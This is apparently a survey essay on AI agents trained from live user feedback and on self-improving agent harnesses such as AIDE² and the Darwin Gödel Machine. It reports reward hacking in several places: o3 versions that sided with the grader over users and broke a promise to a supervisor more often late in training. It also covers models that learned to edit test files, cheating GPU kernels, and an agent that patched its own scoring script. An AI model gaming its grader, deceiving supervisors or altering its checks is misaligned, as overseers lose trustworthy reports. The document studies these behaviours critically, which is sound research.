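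Jain says that Cursor looks for consistent changes across several measures of live quality instead of relying on one. This helps if the measures have different weaknesses, but the quick measures will all miss a fault that nobody has noticed yet. Cursor could use evidence that arrives later to check its rewards instead of training on it directly. For instance, its tool for tracing code back to the agent's requests could show how often kept edits from a random sample needed a bug fix within two months. If one version's edits were kept more often but also needed more fixes, the company would know that its reward had become misleading.

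Longer tasks slow down even the quick signals. In March 2026, Composer usually got a reaction within an hour of suggesting an edit. Jackson and colleagues expect future agents to work in the background and check in with the user every few hours or less often. An agent that spends eight hours on one task might get only one verdict, compared with sixteen from half-hour tasks. The task would also outlast a five-hour cycle. Jackson and colleagues expect the verdict to be clearer, since the user judges a finished result. But it would cover hundreds of steps, making it necessary to determine during training which steps helped or hurt the result.

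It is unclear whether the five-hour loop is still running. SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor in August 2026 (Cursor, 2026). *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that the product became Grok Build in November but kept its agent harness. Grok 4.5's training included trillions of tokens of Cursor data, some of it from developers' work with agents. This stored data can teach a model how people work, but it isn't on-policy, because other models produced the agents' side of it. *Introducing Grok 4.6* (SpaceXAI, 2026) describes reinforcement learning on a range of agent tasks but does not mention live feedback.

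### Models that side with their grader

Jackson and colleagues write that Composer "figured out" how to avoid a penalty, but trial and error could produce the same habit in a model with no concept of a reward. The difference matters because a model that only learned a habit may stop once the habit is penalized, while one that pursues the reward itself may look for another way to get it.

It is hard to tell a model that tries to please its grader from one that tries to do what its users want, because they behave the same way whenever the grader rewards what users want. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two by changing what models believed. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, the automatic grader preferred one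 way of writing a list in Python and users preferred another. The other copy's documents reversed the preferences. Both copies then wrote code, and the measure was

gap = share using a style when the grader prefers it − share using it when users prefer it

A large positive gap means the model's style follows the grader. The documents had to cover both the grader and users because a model that learned only the grader's preference might assume users shared it. Højmark and colleagues used documents rather than stating the preferences in the prompt because models sometimes recognized such prompts as tests and chose the answer they thought the testers wanted.

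They first tried the method on three models, trained to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership respectively. It mostly identified the right party, although the model trained to please users leaned slightly toward the grader on three of four sets of tasks.

The researchers then tested four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in a training run that left out safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided more with the grader when it conflicted with users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented EU law. When two of the others conflicted, the gap between them changed comparatively little. If later versions were simply better at absorbing documents, every gap should have widened, so that explanation is less likely.

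Another experiment tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, but it could then finish its coding task only by breaking that promise.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

According to the documents in both conditions, OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite of what the grader rewarded. The late version had already broken the promise at close to the 87% rate before it saw any documents, so the documents didn't teach it to lie. Learning that the grader rewarded honesty changed its behavior. A team that tested this version while it believed honesty was being graded would have greatly overestimated how trustworthy it was.

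Training on tasks that reward cheating seems to strengthen the tendency to favor the grader. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained two models on coding tasks, where they learned to pass by editing the test files. On short Python tasks, the average gap in favor of the grader was 86 points for the model based on gpt-oss-120b, compared with 33 for the original. For the model based on Kimi K2.5, it was 15 points, compared with 2 for the original. The invented documents never mentioned editing tests, so the models had probably learned something broader than that one trick.

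Højmark and colleagues used mostly short tasks, and their evidence that the tendency grows during training comes from a single run. They didn't test Composer or any model trained on live users. In Cursor's loop, the grader's verdict depends partly on users' reactions, so it should conflict with what users want less often than in the experiment. But the two did conflict over the clarifying questions, and a model that had learned to follow the reward would act against the user's wishes whenever that happened again.

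Højmark and colleagues suggest that developers could use a sudden rise in the gap during training as a warning that the grader is rewarding something they didn't intend, though nobody has validated this use. Each measurement requires training at least two extra copies of the model, so a team that releases a version every five hours could probably measure the gap only occasionally.

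## An agent that rewrites its own code: AIDE²

AIDE², a system from the company Weco AI, leaves more of the work to agents than Cursor does with Composer. Cursor's engineers wrote the program that trains Composer and corrected the rewards when the model found ways to exploit them. In AIDE², one agent rewrites another's harness, and the system tests the new version on a set of research tasks and keeps it if it scores highest so far. In its main run, AIDE² worked on its own for eight days.

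### From proofs to benchmark tests

The idea of a program that rewrites its own code is older than language models. Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Gödel Machines*, a theoretical paper that first appeared in 2003, describes a program that can rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving that the rewrite is useful. The proof starts from axioms that describe the hardware, the program's initial code and its goal. Nobody can supply such a proof for a typical change to an AI agent. For example, a new tool for running tests might help or hinder a coding agent, depending on how the underlying model was trained.

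*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) replaced the proof with a benchmark. The system starts with a simple coding agent that can run commands and edit files, including its own code. In each round, a separate model reads the log of a failed task and proposes one general improvement. The agent adds it to a copy of its own code, and the system tests the copy. The system archives every copy that can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent.

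The system then draws the next parent from the archive at random, giving each agent the weight

1 / ( 1 + e^(−10(s − 0.5)) ) × 1 / ( 1 + c )

where s is the share of tasks the agent solves and c is the number of working copies it has already produced. An agent that solves 50% of the tasks and has four working copies gets a weight of 0.10. One that solves 30% and has none gets 0.12, so the system is slightly more likely to build on the weaker agent. This gives it a way out of dead ends.

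Zhang and colleagues ran the system for 80 rounds on each of two benchmarks: SWE-bench, which uses real problems from Python projects, and Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. They also ran control versions with parts removed.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot (50 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Starting agent makes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
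| No archive, always edits the latest working version | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| Always edits the highest scorer | 39.7% | 30.0% |

Without the archive, one bad change makes every later improvement harder, and the agent hardly improved. Guo and colleagues' game-playing agents also benefited greatly from being able to return to an earlier state.

The control in which the starting agent makes every change tests whether self-improvement helps, because the improved agents never make changes themselves. It finished 11 points behind the full system on SWE-bench and 10 points, or five tasks, behind on Polyglot. Three runs of the full system on Polyglot averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so its result there was repeatable, but the control's figure appears to come from a single run. One reason for the gap may be that improved agents break their own code less often. On SWE-bench, 51.3%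 of the full system's new agents could still edit code, compared with 32.5% of the control's, so the full system had more candidates to choose from. A full run on SWE-bench cost about $22,000 and a control run about $10,000, so the control might have caught up if the same amount had been spent on it.

The best Polyglot agent scored 38.0% on the 50 tasks that the system used to choose it, but only 30.7% on the whole benchmark. The starting agent scored about 14% on both, so nearly a third of the measured gain disappeared on the whole benchmark. Much of the gain was still real, since the agent that developed on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the starting agent's score, without having used Polyglot before.

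### Two loops

AIDE² applies the same idea to research. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes two nested loops. In the inner loop, a research agent gets working code and a number to improve. For example, the code might predict house prices, and the number might measure their accuracy. The agent writes a new version, runs it, looks at the score and tries again until it has spent a fixed amount of money. It then submits one version.

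In the outer loop, a second agent rewrites the code of the first. It can change how the inner agent decides which solution to work on next, what goes into its prompts and which solution it submits. The system runs the rewritten agent on every task several times and gives it a grade:

grade = (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T) / T

Here T is the number of tasks, and each r is the average score on hidden data of the solutions submitted for one task. The tasks cover training machine-learning models, writing programs for optimization puzzles, and improving the harnesses of other agents. If the new grade is the highest so far, the rewritten agent becomes the incumbent, and the outer agent edits it in the next step.

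The first inner agent was a pared-down version of AIDE, an earlier research agent. The outer agent was one that Weco's staff had developed over two years and that the company uses in production. The outer agent ran on Claude Opus 4.7, while the inner agents ran on Gemini 3 Flash, a cheaper model, because testing an agent costs much more than proposing one.

The outer agent stayed the same throughout the main run, so strictly speaking, a human-built agent repeatedly improved a different agent of similar design. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, by contrast, each improved agent could make the next change itself.

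### Public and private scores

The inner agent sees only its scores on public data, while the outer loop selects agents by their scores on private data that the inner agent can't see. If the agent tries 200 programs on the public half of the house-price records and submits the best, it will partly be choosing the program that happened to suit those houses. Scores on the private half would show whether a rewrite had only made the agent fit the public half more closely.

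The separation seems to have affected many decisions. Across three runs, about a quarter of the rewrites that the system graded and rejected had beaten the incumbent on public scores, so a gate that used those scores could have accepted them. Some of these rejections may have been mistakes, since a real improvement can get a low private grade by chance.

The private data are hidden only from the inner agent. The outer agent sees the grades and can examine the results behind them, so it could gradually fit its rewrites to the private data across 99 proposals. Guo and colleagues found a similar danger when they revealed the scores from their hidden games and most models then did worse. Srikanth and colleagues needed other benchmarks to test whether the gains in AIDE² extend beyond the tasks used for selection.

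The budget has to be fixed because a research agent can often find a better solution by trying more of them. Without a limit, the outer agent could raise the grade by letting the inner agent run twice as long. The limit covers both the model's tokens and the cost of running its solutions, so an accepted rewrite has to achieve more with the same money. The outer agent proposed several schemes for the inner agent to combine or vote on solutions, but none was good enough to keep, and the outer agent noted in its analyses that the extra model calls used up money that could have gone to further attempts. The limit doesn't cover the eight-day search, so a fair test of the whole method would compare it with spending the same total on repeated attempts.

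### Seven accepted rewrites

AIDE² accepted seven of the 99 rewrites in the main run, at steps 2, 6, 28, 39, 47, 63 and 85. The incumbent's grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, while the human-built agent scored 0.749 on the same tasks. AIDE² accepted two rewrites in one repeat run and four in the other.

The biggest changes were to the inner agent's search and memory. The starting agent always worked on its highest-scoring solution, so nearly everything it tried could descend from one early draft. The final agent chooses among five strategies, such as a conservative change or an aggressive rewrite. Most of the time it uses UCB1, a rule that in its standard form picks the strategy with the highest value of

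average score + √( 2 ln N / n )

where N is the total number of attempts and n is the number with that strategy. After 20 attempts, a strategy that averaged 0.60 over four tries gets 1.82, and one that averaged 0.70 over ten tries gets 1.47. The agent therefore tries the first one again, because it knows less about it. Every five steps, it also takes the best solution so far and continues with a different strategy, which helps when the leading approach has stopped producing gains.

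The starting agent put the code and output of every previous attempt into its prompts, while the final agent used short summaries. By the end of a run, the final agent's prompts were 7 to about 50 times smaller, depending on the benchmark. With a fixed budget, shorter prompts allow more attempts.

Some of the accepted code does nothing. The final agent penalizes solutions whose scores are far from the median score of the best solutions, to avoid submitting one that scored well by luck. When Srikanth and colleagues replayed this rule on later runs, it had never changed the agent's choice. The gate accepts or rejects a rewrite as a whole, so a useless rule can be accepted along with a useful one. Srikanth and colleagues say it is unclear which parts of the final agent account for its performance.

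### How the highest grade rewards luck

An agent's grade varies from one test to the next, and Srikanth and colleagues treat differences of about 0.004 to 0.007 as noise. Yet the outer loop accepts any rewrite whose grade beats the incumbent's, however small the margin.

Suppose all 99 rewrites were exactly as good as the starting agent, with a true grade of 0.703, and each measured grade had a standard error of 0.01. The highest measured grade would then be about 0.728 on average, an apparent rise of 0.025 from luck alone. For luck to explain the whole rise of 0.075, the standard error would have to be about 0.03. That seems unlikely, because the differences that Srikanth and colleagues describe as noise are small, but luck could still account for part of the rise.

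The number of accepted rewrites is even weaker evidence. In a sequence of equally good agents, the chance that the kth one has the highest grade so far is 1/k. The expected number of new records among 99 rewrites is therefore

1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100 ≈ 4.2

The two and four acceptances in the repeat runs are no more than luck would produce. Luck would also produce seven or more acceptances about one time in nine. Rewrites that failed to run got no grade, which lowers these figures slightly. The accepted rewrites may still have been better, but a series of new records can't establish that.

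A lucky grade also makes later progress harder. If the incumbent's true grade is 0.74 but it scored 0.76, the system will probably reject a rewrite whose true grade is 0.75. Srikanth and colleagues acknowledge that a single false acceptance can derail the rest of the search. Testing each apparent winner again and counting only the new result would remove much of this bias. Researchers have also designed statistical gates that limit false acceptances.

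### Results on outside benchmarks

Four benchmarks not used for selection provide much better evidence. ALE-Bench contains optimization problems from programming contests, MLE-Bench contains data-science competitions, and FML-Bench contains tasks based on machine-learning research code. On WeatherBench 2, the agents improved the core of a physics-based weather model, a kind of problem that did not appear in the run. The table gives each average with its standard error, and higher is better.

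| Agent | ALE-Bench (contest performance) | MLE-Bench (percentile, from 0 to 1) | WeatherBench 2 (gain in forecast skill) | FML-Bench (improvement) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 1536 ± 33 | 0.678 ± 0.006 | 0.262 ± 0.205 | 15.0% ± 0.9 |
| Incumbent from step 47 | 1713 ± 26 | 0.730 ± 0.005 | 0.798 ± 0.003 | 19.7% ± 1.2 |
| Final agent, from step 85 | 1790 ± 9 | 0.722 ± 0.011 | 0.793 ± 0.005 | 19.9% ± 1.1 |
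| Human-built agent | 1511 ± 35 | 0.708 ± 0.007 | 0.404 ± 0.193 | 19.6% ± 1.0 |

The final agent beats the starting agent on all four benchmarks, by more than three standard errors on each except WeatherBench 2, which had only three runs per agent. Luck in the selection grades cannot explain these gains. FML-Bench limits steps instead of cost, so the improvement there doesn't come from using cheaper prompts to make more attempts.

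The comparison with the human-built agent is closer. The final agent is far ahead on ALE-Bench, but the human-built agent is a weaker baseline there than on the other benchmarks, since it did no better than the pared-down agent that AIDE² started with. The final agent's lead on MLE-Bench is about one standard error, and the two agents are practically level on FML-Bench. On WeatherBench 2, both improved agents found the same kind of solution in all three runs, while the human-built agent found a comparable one at most once.

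The last two accepted rewrites, at steps 63 and 85, clearly helped only on ALE-Bench. On the other three benchmarks, the final agent scored within about one standard error of its predecessor from step 47. Those rewrites may have suited one kind of task, or part of the rise in the grade may have been luck.

Weco built both the human-built agent and AIDE², and its researchers ran the comparison. A weak baseline would make the company's self-improving system look better, so the quality of the human-built agent matters. On FML-Bench, it scored higher than six agents that the benchmark's creators had tested, though the differences among the leaders were small compared with the noise. Srikanth and colleagues left out a seventh agent, which the creators had introduced with the benchmark, because they wanted to compare only agents developed independently of it. A test by another team, with other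 baselines, would be more convincing.

The improvements also carry over to other models, although unevenly. With a budget of $20 per run on ALE-Bench, Gemini 3 Flash scored 1858 in the final harness, while the much more expensive Claude Fable 5 scored 1796 in the starting harness. But at this budget, 48 of the starting agent's runs ended early because their prompts exceeded the model's limit, so part of the advantage comes from fixing an obvious weakness. On MLE-Bench, the new harness made no clear difference to Fable 5's performance.

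### Reward hacking in 38 test pairs

A loop that selects agents by their scores might favor agents that cheat. Srikanth and colleagues tested this on a kind of task that AIDE² hadn't used. Each agent tried to make kernels, small programs that carry out calculations on a graphics chip, run faster in an isolated speed test. The researchers then put the kernels into programs that train three kinds of neural network, giving 38 pairs of a kernel and a training program.

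A pair counted as reward hacking if the kernel was more than 1.02 times as fast in the isolated test but, in training, either crashed or kept less than half of that speedup.

| Agent | Rate of reward hacking | Pairs out of 38 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 55% | 21 |
| Incumbent from step 47 | 39% | 15 |
| Final agent | 32% | 12 |
| Human-built agent | 39% | 15 |

The final agent leads the human-built agent by only three pairs, which could easily be chance, like the three extra correct verdicts of Nubank's address judge. The drop of nine pairs from the starting agent is more convincing, at 24 percentage points, or about twice its standard error. The standard error assumes the pairs are independent, though the same kernel can appear in more than one training program.

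The measure also doesn't separate cheating from unintentional failure. A kernel might be fast on the test's fixed input and slower on the inputs it gets in training, even if the agent didn't try to exploit the test. An agent could also lower its reward-hacking rate by finding fewer speedups, because a kernel with no speedup in the isolated test can't count as reward hacking. Ruling this out requires knowing how much faster each agent made the training programs.

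Srikanth and colleagues call the decline an emergent behavior because reward hacking was not part of the grade. But selecting by private scores already favors agents whose solutions work beyond the test they can see. The final agent's prompts also include a reminder that hidden data will determine its score and that it should prefer solutions that generalize. The decline may therefore be a fairly direct result of the selection method, though the researchers can't say which rewrites caused it.

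### A patch to the scoring script

One selection task had a faulty scoring script that crashed on all test cases if a solution failed a single one. The final agent includes a small patch that prevents this. The outer agent described the patch as "a narrow, low-risk intervention targeting a verified failure mode". Srikanth and colleagues point out that AIDE² repaired the broken evaluation instead of exploiting it.

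The patch may well have made the scoring fairer, but it also made the grades harder to compare. The same solution, handling 49 of 50 cases well, could have scored zero before the patch and nearly full marks afterwards. If there were 20 selection tasks, raising one score from 0 to 0.8 would add 0.04 to the grade, more than half the total rise in the main run. The actual effect could be much smaller, but Srikanth and colleagues don't report how often the script crashed or how much the patch added. The patch can't explain the gains on the outside benchmarks, which use different scoring.

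A more serious problem is that the outer agent's rewrites could affect the scoring at all. An agent that can stop a script from crashing might also be able to make it ignore failed cases, and the loop would reward both changes. It would be safer to let agents report a faulty script but not change how it behaves. Engineers could then fix the script and use it to regrade every earlier agent, so that any remaining gain came from better solutions.

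### Is the better agent also a better improver?

An agent can become better at research tasks without becoming better at improving agents. For the Darwin Gödel Machine, Zhang and colleagues assumed that an agent that gets better at coding also gets better at improving agents, since editing an agent's code is itself a coding task. That assumption may fail even for coding. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) reports that work on a later system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, identified a mismatch between an agent's benchmark score and its potential for self-improvement. That system instead rates each agent by the performance of its descendants. *Hyperagents* (2026) notes another limit of the Darwin Gödel Machine, which is that its agents get their instructions on what to improve from a fixed step designed by people.

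Srikanth and colleagues compared improvers in what they call the ignition test. Both arms started with the incumbent from step 47. That agent rewrote its own code in one arm, and the human-built agent rewrote that code in the other. Each arm had three runs of 50 steps, and only the improver differed.

The runs ended with an average grade of 0.780 when the step-47 agent did the rewriting and 0.782 when the human-built agent did. The step-47 agent may be faster, since it got close to its final level after about 20 steps, compared with about 40 for the human-built one. But Srikanth and colleagues consider both results inconclusive because the runs in each arm varied widely. With only three runs per arm, even a result where every run in one arm finished ahead of every run in the other would occur by chance one time in ten.

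The test also doesn't compare the step-47 agent with the pared-down starting agent it descends from. The step-47 agent could be a much better improver than that starting agent even if it only matched the human-built one. To find out, Weco would have to run a third arm with the starting agent doing the rewriting.

Tests of this kind are rare. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, examined 90 studies that describe their systems as recursive self-improvement. Of the 26 that claimed a better improvement procedure, only four compared an earlier and a later improver from the same starting point with the same budget. The Darwin Gödel Machine's control run doesn't meet this standard, because after the first few rounds the two improvers were working on different agents. The comparison shows that letting the improver change led to better results over a whole run,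 but not how much better the later improver was. Chen and colleagues also found that only 22% of the 90 studies repeated the full loop at least twice and evaluated the results separately.

*MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) reports a clearer result from a similar test. Its system improved an agent for one round and then split into two branches. In the next round, the original improver added 4.9 points to the agent, while an improver that the system had rewritten added 7.2 points to the same agent with the same budget. This is evidence that the rewritten improver was better, although it comes from one starting agent and one budget. It doesn't show that progress accelerates, because by the fifth round the gain per round had fallen to 0.7 points with the original improver and 1.4 with the rewritten one.

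## Are the gains more than extra attempts? A re-test of evolved harnesses

Weco limited its research agents to a fixed budget and tested the final agent on benchmarks outside the search. Several other studies of harness evolution, in which an agent repeatedly edits a harness and tests the result, lacked one or both of these safeguards, so their gains may simply come from giving the agent more attempts at the same tasks. Wang and colleagues tested this possibility in 2026.

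### Two faults in earlier studies

In *Agentic Harness Engineering*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) started with a coding agent whose only tool was a command line and tested it on Terminal-Bench 2, a set of 89 tasks such as recovering a damaged database. In each of ten rounds, the agent attempted every task at least twice, and another agent used reports on the traces to edit the harness. The pass rate on a single attempt rose from 69.7% to 77.0%.

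Wang and colleagues find two faults in studies like this. First, the studies don't compare the evolved harness with trying each task several times. Ten rounds gave the system at least 20 attempts at every task, but nobody measured what the original harness could do with 20 attempts. Second, the studies use the same tasks for the search and the final score, so the harness can improve its score by storing fixes for those tasks.

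A test on different tasks supports the second criticism. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems, Lin and colleagues' evolved harness solved 75.6% and the original solved 75.2%, a difference of two tasks. The evolved harness used 12% fewer tokens. It also raised the scores of three other model families by 5 to 10 points on Terminal-Bench, but those were the same 89 tasks, so stored fixes could have helped there too.

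*Meta-Harness* (2026) states that it used the same 89 tasks for its search and its final score. It argues that the aim was to find a harness that does well on a hard public benchmark, and that setting tasks aside would have left too little to learn from. That is reasonable if the goal is to do well on those 89 tasks, but it makes the score a poor guide to performance on new ones. Some of its other experiments did use unseen data. On nine new text-classification datasets, its harness averaged 73.1%, compared with 70.2% for the playbook method ACE.

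Missing baselines are a problem in neighboring fields too. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) found that simple methods often match elaborate systems that evolve programs.

### Four ways to use five attempts

Wang and colleagues compared four methods on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a corrected version of the same 89 tasks. Every method started with the same basic harness and had a budget of five attempts per task:

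- **Independent attempts:** the agent tries the task five times from scratch.
- **Successive revision:** each new attempt starts with a summary of the previous one.
- **One evolved harness:** the agent tries all the tasks once, another agent edits the shared harness, and this repeats for five rounds.
- **A harness for each task:** an agent edits the harness between attempts, but each task has its own copy.

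Wang and colleagues ran each method with and without access to the tests that come with the tasks. With access, the agents learned whether each attempt had passed and could submit one that had. Without it, the agent making independent attempts chose the answer it thought best, and the other methods used the latest answer or harness. The budget excludes the resources used to edit harnesses, which they consider small.

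They report two measures, pass@1 and pass@5. Suppose an agent attempts four tasks five times each, and passes the first task five times, the second three times, the third once and the fourth never. It passed 9 of 20 attempts, so pass@1 is 45%. It passed three of the four tasks at least once, so pass@5 is 75%. A better harness should raise pass@1, while pass@5 can be much higher than pass@1 even if the agent has not improved.

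The table gives averages over three models, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini, with two runs each.

| Method | Without tests, pass@1 | With tests, pass@1 | With tests, pass@5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting harness, one attempt | 68.2% | 67.6% | – |
| Independent attempts | 72.3% | 82.0% | 82.0% |
| Successive revision | 69.3% | 76.9% | 87.1% |
| One evolved harness | 67.4% | 69.7% | 79.0% |
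| A harness for each task | 71.8% | 75.5% | 85.6% |

Without tests, the evolved harness did slightly worse than the one it started from. GPT-5.4's score fell from 75.3% to 69.7%, probably because the editing agent had to guess which attempts had gone wrong.

The pass@1 column is misleading for the setting with tests. Wang and colleagues define pass@1 as the average over all attempts, but by that definition five independent attempts with an unchanged harness would score about 68%, the same as one attempt. The 82.0% reported for them must instead be the share of tasks that the agent passed at least once, which is why it equals pass@5. It is therefore not comparable with the evolved harness's 69.7%, which measures success in a single attempt.

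Pass@5 is a fairer comparison, and the gap there is only 3 points. It comes entirely from GPT-5.4 mini, which scored 74.1% with independent attempts and 64.6% with the evolved harness. The two stronger models averaged 86.0% with independent attempts and 86.3% with the evolved harness. The results therefore give little reason to prefer the evolved harness on these tasks, but they don't show that it is worse for strong models.

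Doubling the budget to ten attempts with Claude Opus 4.6 made little difference. With tests, independent attempts solved 88.7% of tasks at least once, and the evolved harness solved 86.5%. Editing a harness for each task reached 94.4%, slightly above the 93.1% for successive revision. Wang and colleagues attribute that last difference to variation between runs.

### Testing the evolved harness on new tasks

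A shared harness is meant to be reused, so the more important test is on tasks that weren't used to develop it. Wang and colleagues split the 89 tasks into 45 for the search, 10 for choosing the best harness and 34 for the final test. The average pass rate on the 34 was 63.2% with both the starting harness and the evolved one. Claude Opus 4.6 gained 1.2 points, GPT-5.4 didn't change and GPT-5.4 mini lost 1.4.

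With 34 tasks and two runs, one success equals about 1.5 points, so each of those changes is roughly one success. The test could also have missed a useful improvement. Each harness had 204 attempts across the three models. If the new harness turned 15 failures into successes and 15 successes into failures, the standard error of the difference would be √30 / 204, or 2.7 points. A true gain of 5 points would be within two standard errors of the measured zero. The real uncertainty is probably larger, because all 204 attempts were at the same 34 tasks.

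The edits help explain the result. The agent editing the shared harness added sensible features, such as shortening very long outputs, adding reminders about the time limit and checking that required files existed. These rarely helped with the hardest tasks, where the model lacked the necessary knowledge or reasoning. When each task had its own harness, the edits were much more specific. For example, after the agent miscounted the tokens in a dataset, the new prompt contained the right counting procedure and facts about that dataset. According to Wang and colleagues, a competent agent could have found much of this information in a single attempt.

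### When repeated attempts aren't an alternative

Repeated attempts help most when tests can identify a success, but live agents often have no such tests. Independent attempts gained 14.4 points with tests and only 4.1 when the model had to choose among them itself. As with Reflexion, the value of another attempt depends on the checker. Some tasks also can't be repeated. The online shop's agent can issue a refund only once, but it could use a better harness for that attempt.

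An evolved harness can also be reused on later tasks without repeating the search. Five rounds on the 55 tasks used for searching and choosing take 275 attempts. Making five attempts instead of one at every new task would add that many after about 69 tasks. If an evolved harness helped new tasks as much as five attempts do, it would require fewer attempts overall from then on. Wang and colleagues found no such gain in their test, so this argument depends on finding a method whose improvements carry over to new tasks.

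### Later studies with gains on new tasks

Two later studies did find such gains. HarnessCompass, which rejects edits that mention particular tasks, searched on 50 SWE-bench Verified tasks and left 450 for testing. With GPT-5.4, Zhang and colleagues report the following pass rates on the 450:

| Harness | Pass rate on 450 new tasks |
|---|---|
| Starting harness | 51.6% |
| Evolved by the method of Lin and colleagues | 54.7% |
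| Evolved by HarnessCompass | 60.4% |

A gain of 8.8 points on 450 tasks is unlikely to be luck. The method that gained nothing in the re-test gained about 3 points here, and both results are consistent with a small real benefit. However, Zhang and colleagues turned off GPT-5.4's extended reasoning. In Lin and colleagues' earlier study, the same model solved 75.2% of the full benchmark with a similarly minimal harness and high reasoning effort, so a harness may add less when the model can reason at length.

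The study also shows why the search score is a poor guide to performance on new tasks. When the researchers let the agent report its own difficulties with the harness, the pass rate on the 50 search tasks rose from 62% to 66%, but on the new tasks it fell from 58.4% to 55.8%. A release gate that used only the search tasks would have accepted the change. Combining separately developed edits and discarding questionable ones then raised the rate on new tasks to 60.4%.

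In the other study, *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (Xu, 2026), the same model attempts the tasks and edits its own harness, starting from 49 lines of code. Each of five rounds uses 60 new tasks from five benchmarks, so a fix that works only on one task doesn't help in the next round. On held-out tasks from the same benchmarks, GPT-5.6 Sol's average score rose by 5.0 points and GLM-5.3's by 5.3. Three separate searches with GPT-5.6 Sol each gained more than 4.5 points. On held-out Terminal-Bench tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 66.7% to 84.7%.

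Much of this gain came from repairing the very basic starting harness, which had no limit on how long a command could run or how much text it could return. One long output could exceed the model's input limit and end the attempt. For GPT-5.6 Sol, nearly all of the improvement came from attempts that had previously crashed or run out of time. The final harness averaged 60.6%, about the same as the 59.6% for Codex, which OpenAI's engineers built. This is useful for a team without such a harness, but it doesn't show that the method can improve a good one. Repairs to crashes and timeouts don't explain all of the gain for GLM-5.3, since more than half of it came from attempts that had previously ended with a wrong answer.

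The method can also lower scores. GPT-5.6 Luna, a weaker model, ended 9.2 points below where it started. Its harness deleted older parts of the conversation to save space, sometimes including the user's request. Attempts then took longer because the agent was missing information, but the model attributed the delay to repeated, useless steps and cut the history further, from 480,000 characters to 48,000. Xu's loop accepted any new version that ran, without checking whether it scored better than the old one.

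Because the tasks were new, the gains in both studies can't come from repeated practice on them. But neither study gave the starting harness extra attempts at those tasks, so we don't know whether spending the same money that way would have helped more. *HarnessOpt-Bench* (2026) standardizes part of this comparison. It gives every system that edits harnesses the same resources and the same fixed sets of tasks for development, validation and testing, and never shows it the test results.

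### Games that reward new tools

Wang and colleagues suspected that Terminal-Bench left little for a harness to improve, because a command line is enough for most of the tasks the models can solve. They therefore tried games, where the agent must learn unfamiliar rules and gets detailed feedback as it plays.

ARC-AGI-3 contains small visual puzzles whose rules and goals the agent has to discover. Each level that the agent completes earns

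min( 1.15, (human actions / agent actions)² )

An agent that needs twice as many actions as a person to finish a level therefore gets 0.25 for that level. Later levels count for more in a game's score, which the table gives out of 100. Each agent could take up to 2,000 actions per game and started with VISTA, a harness designed for these puzzles. In one version, the agent couldn't keep notes on the game. In another it could, and in the last it could also write its own tools, instructions and automatic rules.

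| Harness | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed, without notes | 43.3 | 21.1 |
| With notes | 59.3 | 25.9 |
| With notes, tools and other changes | 77.5 | 38.2 |

The full version beat the fixed one in 19 of the 25 games with Opus 4.8 and in 18 with Terra, so a few lucky games don't explain the averages. Part of the improvement comes from restoring the notes that VISTA normally has. Tools and other changes added another 18.2 points for Opus 4.8 and 12.3 for Terra. The budget counted only game actions, not the computation used to write and run tools.

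One puzzle shows why tools matter so much here. Terra had to match symbols made of 5 × 5 squares, but it misread them as 7 × 7. When it could only write notes, it recorded long lists of failed combinations and was still on the second of six levels after 1,415 actions. When it could write tools, it made one that read the squares exactly and another that recognized rotated and reflected symbols. It finished all six levels in 256 actions. Across all the games, the agents used each tool about ten times on average, so a tool could save more work than it took to write, even within a single game.

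The gains were smaller on five strategy and management games from EdgeBench, where agents had 12 hours to write and improve a game-playing program. Editing the harness during that time raised the average best score from 48.3 to 54.7 with Opus 4.8 and from 45.9 to 49.8 with GPT-5.4. This comparison is stricter in one respect, because time spent editing counted toward the 12 hours. But GPT-5.4 scored higher with editing in only three of the five games.

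In both sets of games, the agent adapted its harness to each game separately. Wang and colleagues didn't test whether a harness developed for one game helped in another, and a tool that compares symbols in one puzzle may be useless in the next. The results support changing a harness during a long, unfamiliar task, which is different from evolving one harness for many tasks.

### Learning curves instead of a single final score

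A final score also doesn't show how an agent reached it or what resources the improvement took. To measure both, Singh, Bakhtin and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Plasticity*, had models play 20 rounds of chess, Go and Hex, a board game in which players try to connect two sides of the board. After each round, the agent studied its training games and revised its own tools and notes. The researchers tested every version on those training games, on separate games against similar opponents and on games against stronger ones. The agent never saw results from the last two groups.

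In the harder of two chess settings, Claude Fable 5's score against similar opponents rose from 37.5% to an average of 73.3% over the last five versions. GPT-5.6 Sol began near zero and reached 36.9%, so it gained about as many points as Fable despite a much lower final score. The starting scores are uncertain because each is based on only 12 games. For Fable's 37.5%, the standard error could be as much as 14 points.

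The stronger opponents test whether an improvement extends beyond the conditions in which the agent learned. Singh and colleagues generally found smaller or less consistent gains against them than against similar opponents. In Go, Fable 5 went from 20% to 80% against similar opponents and from 0% to 50% against stronger ones. In Hex, however, Sol gained more against stronger opponents (50 points) than against similar ones (37.5 points).

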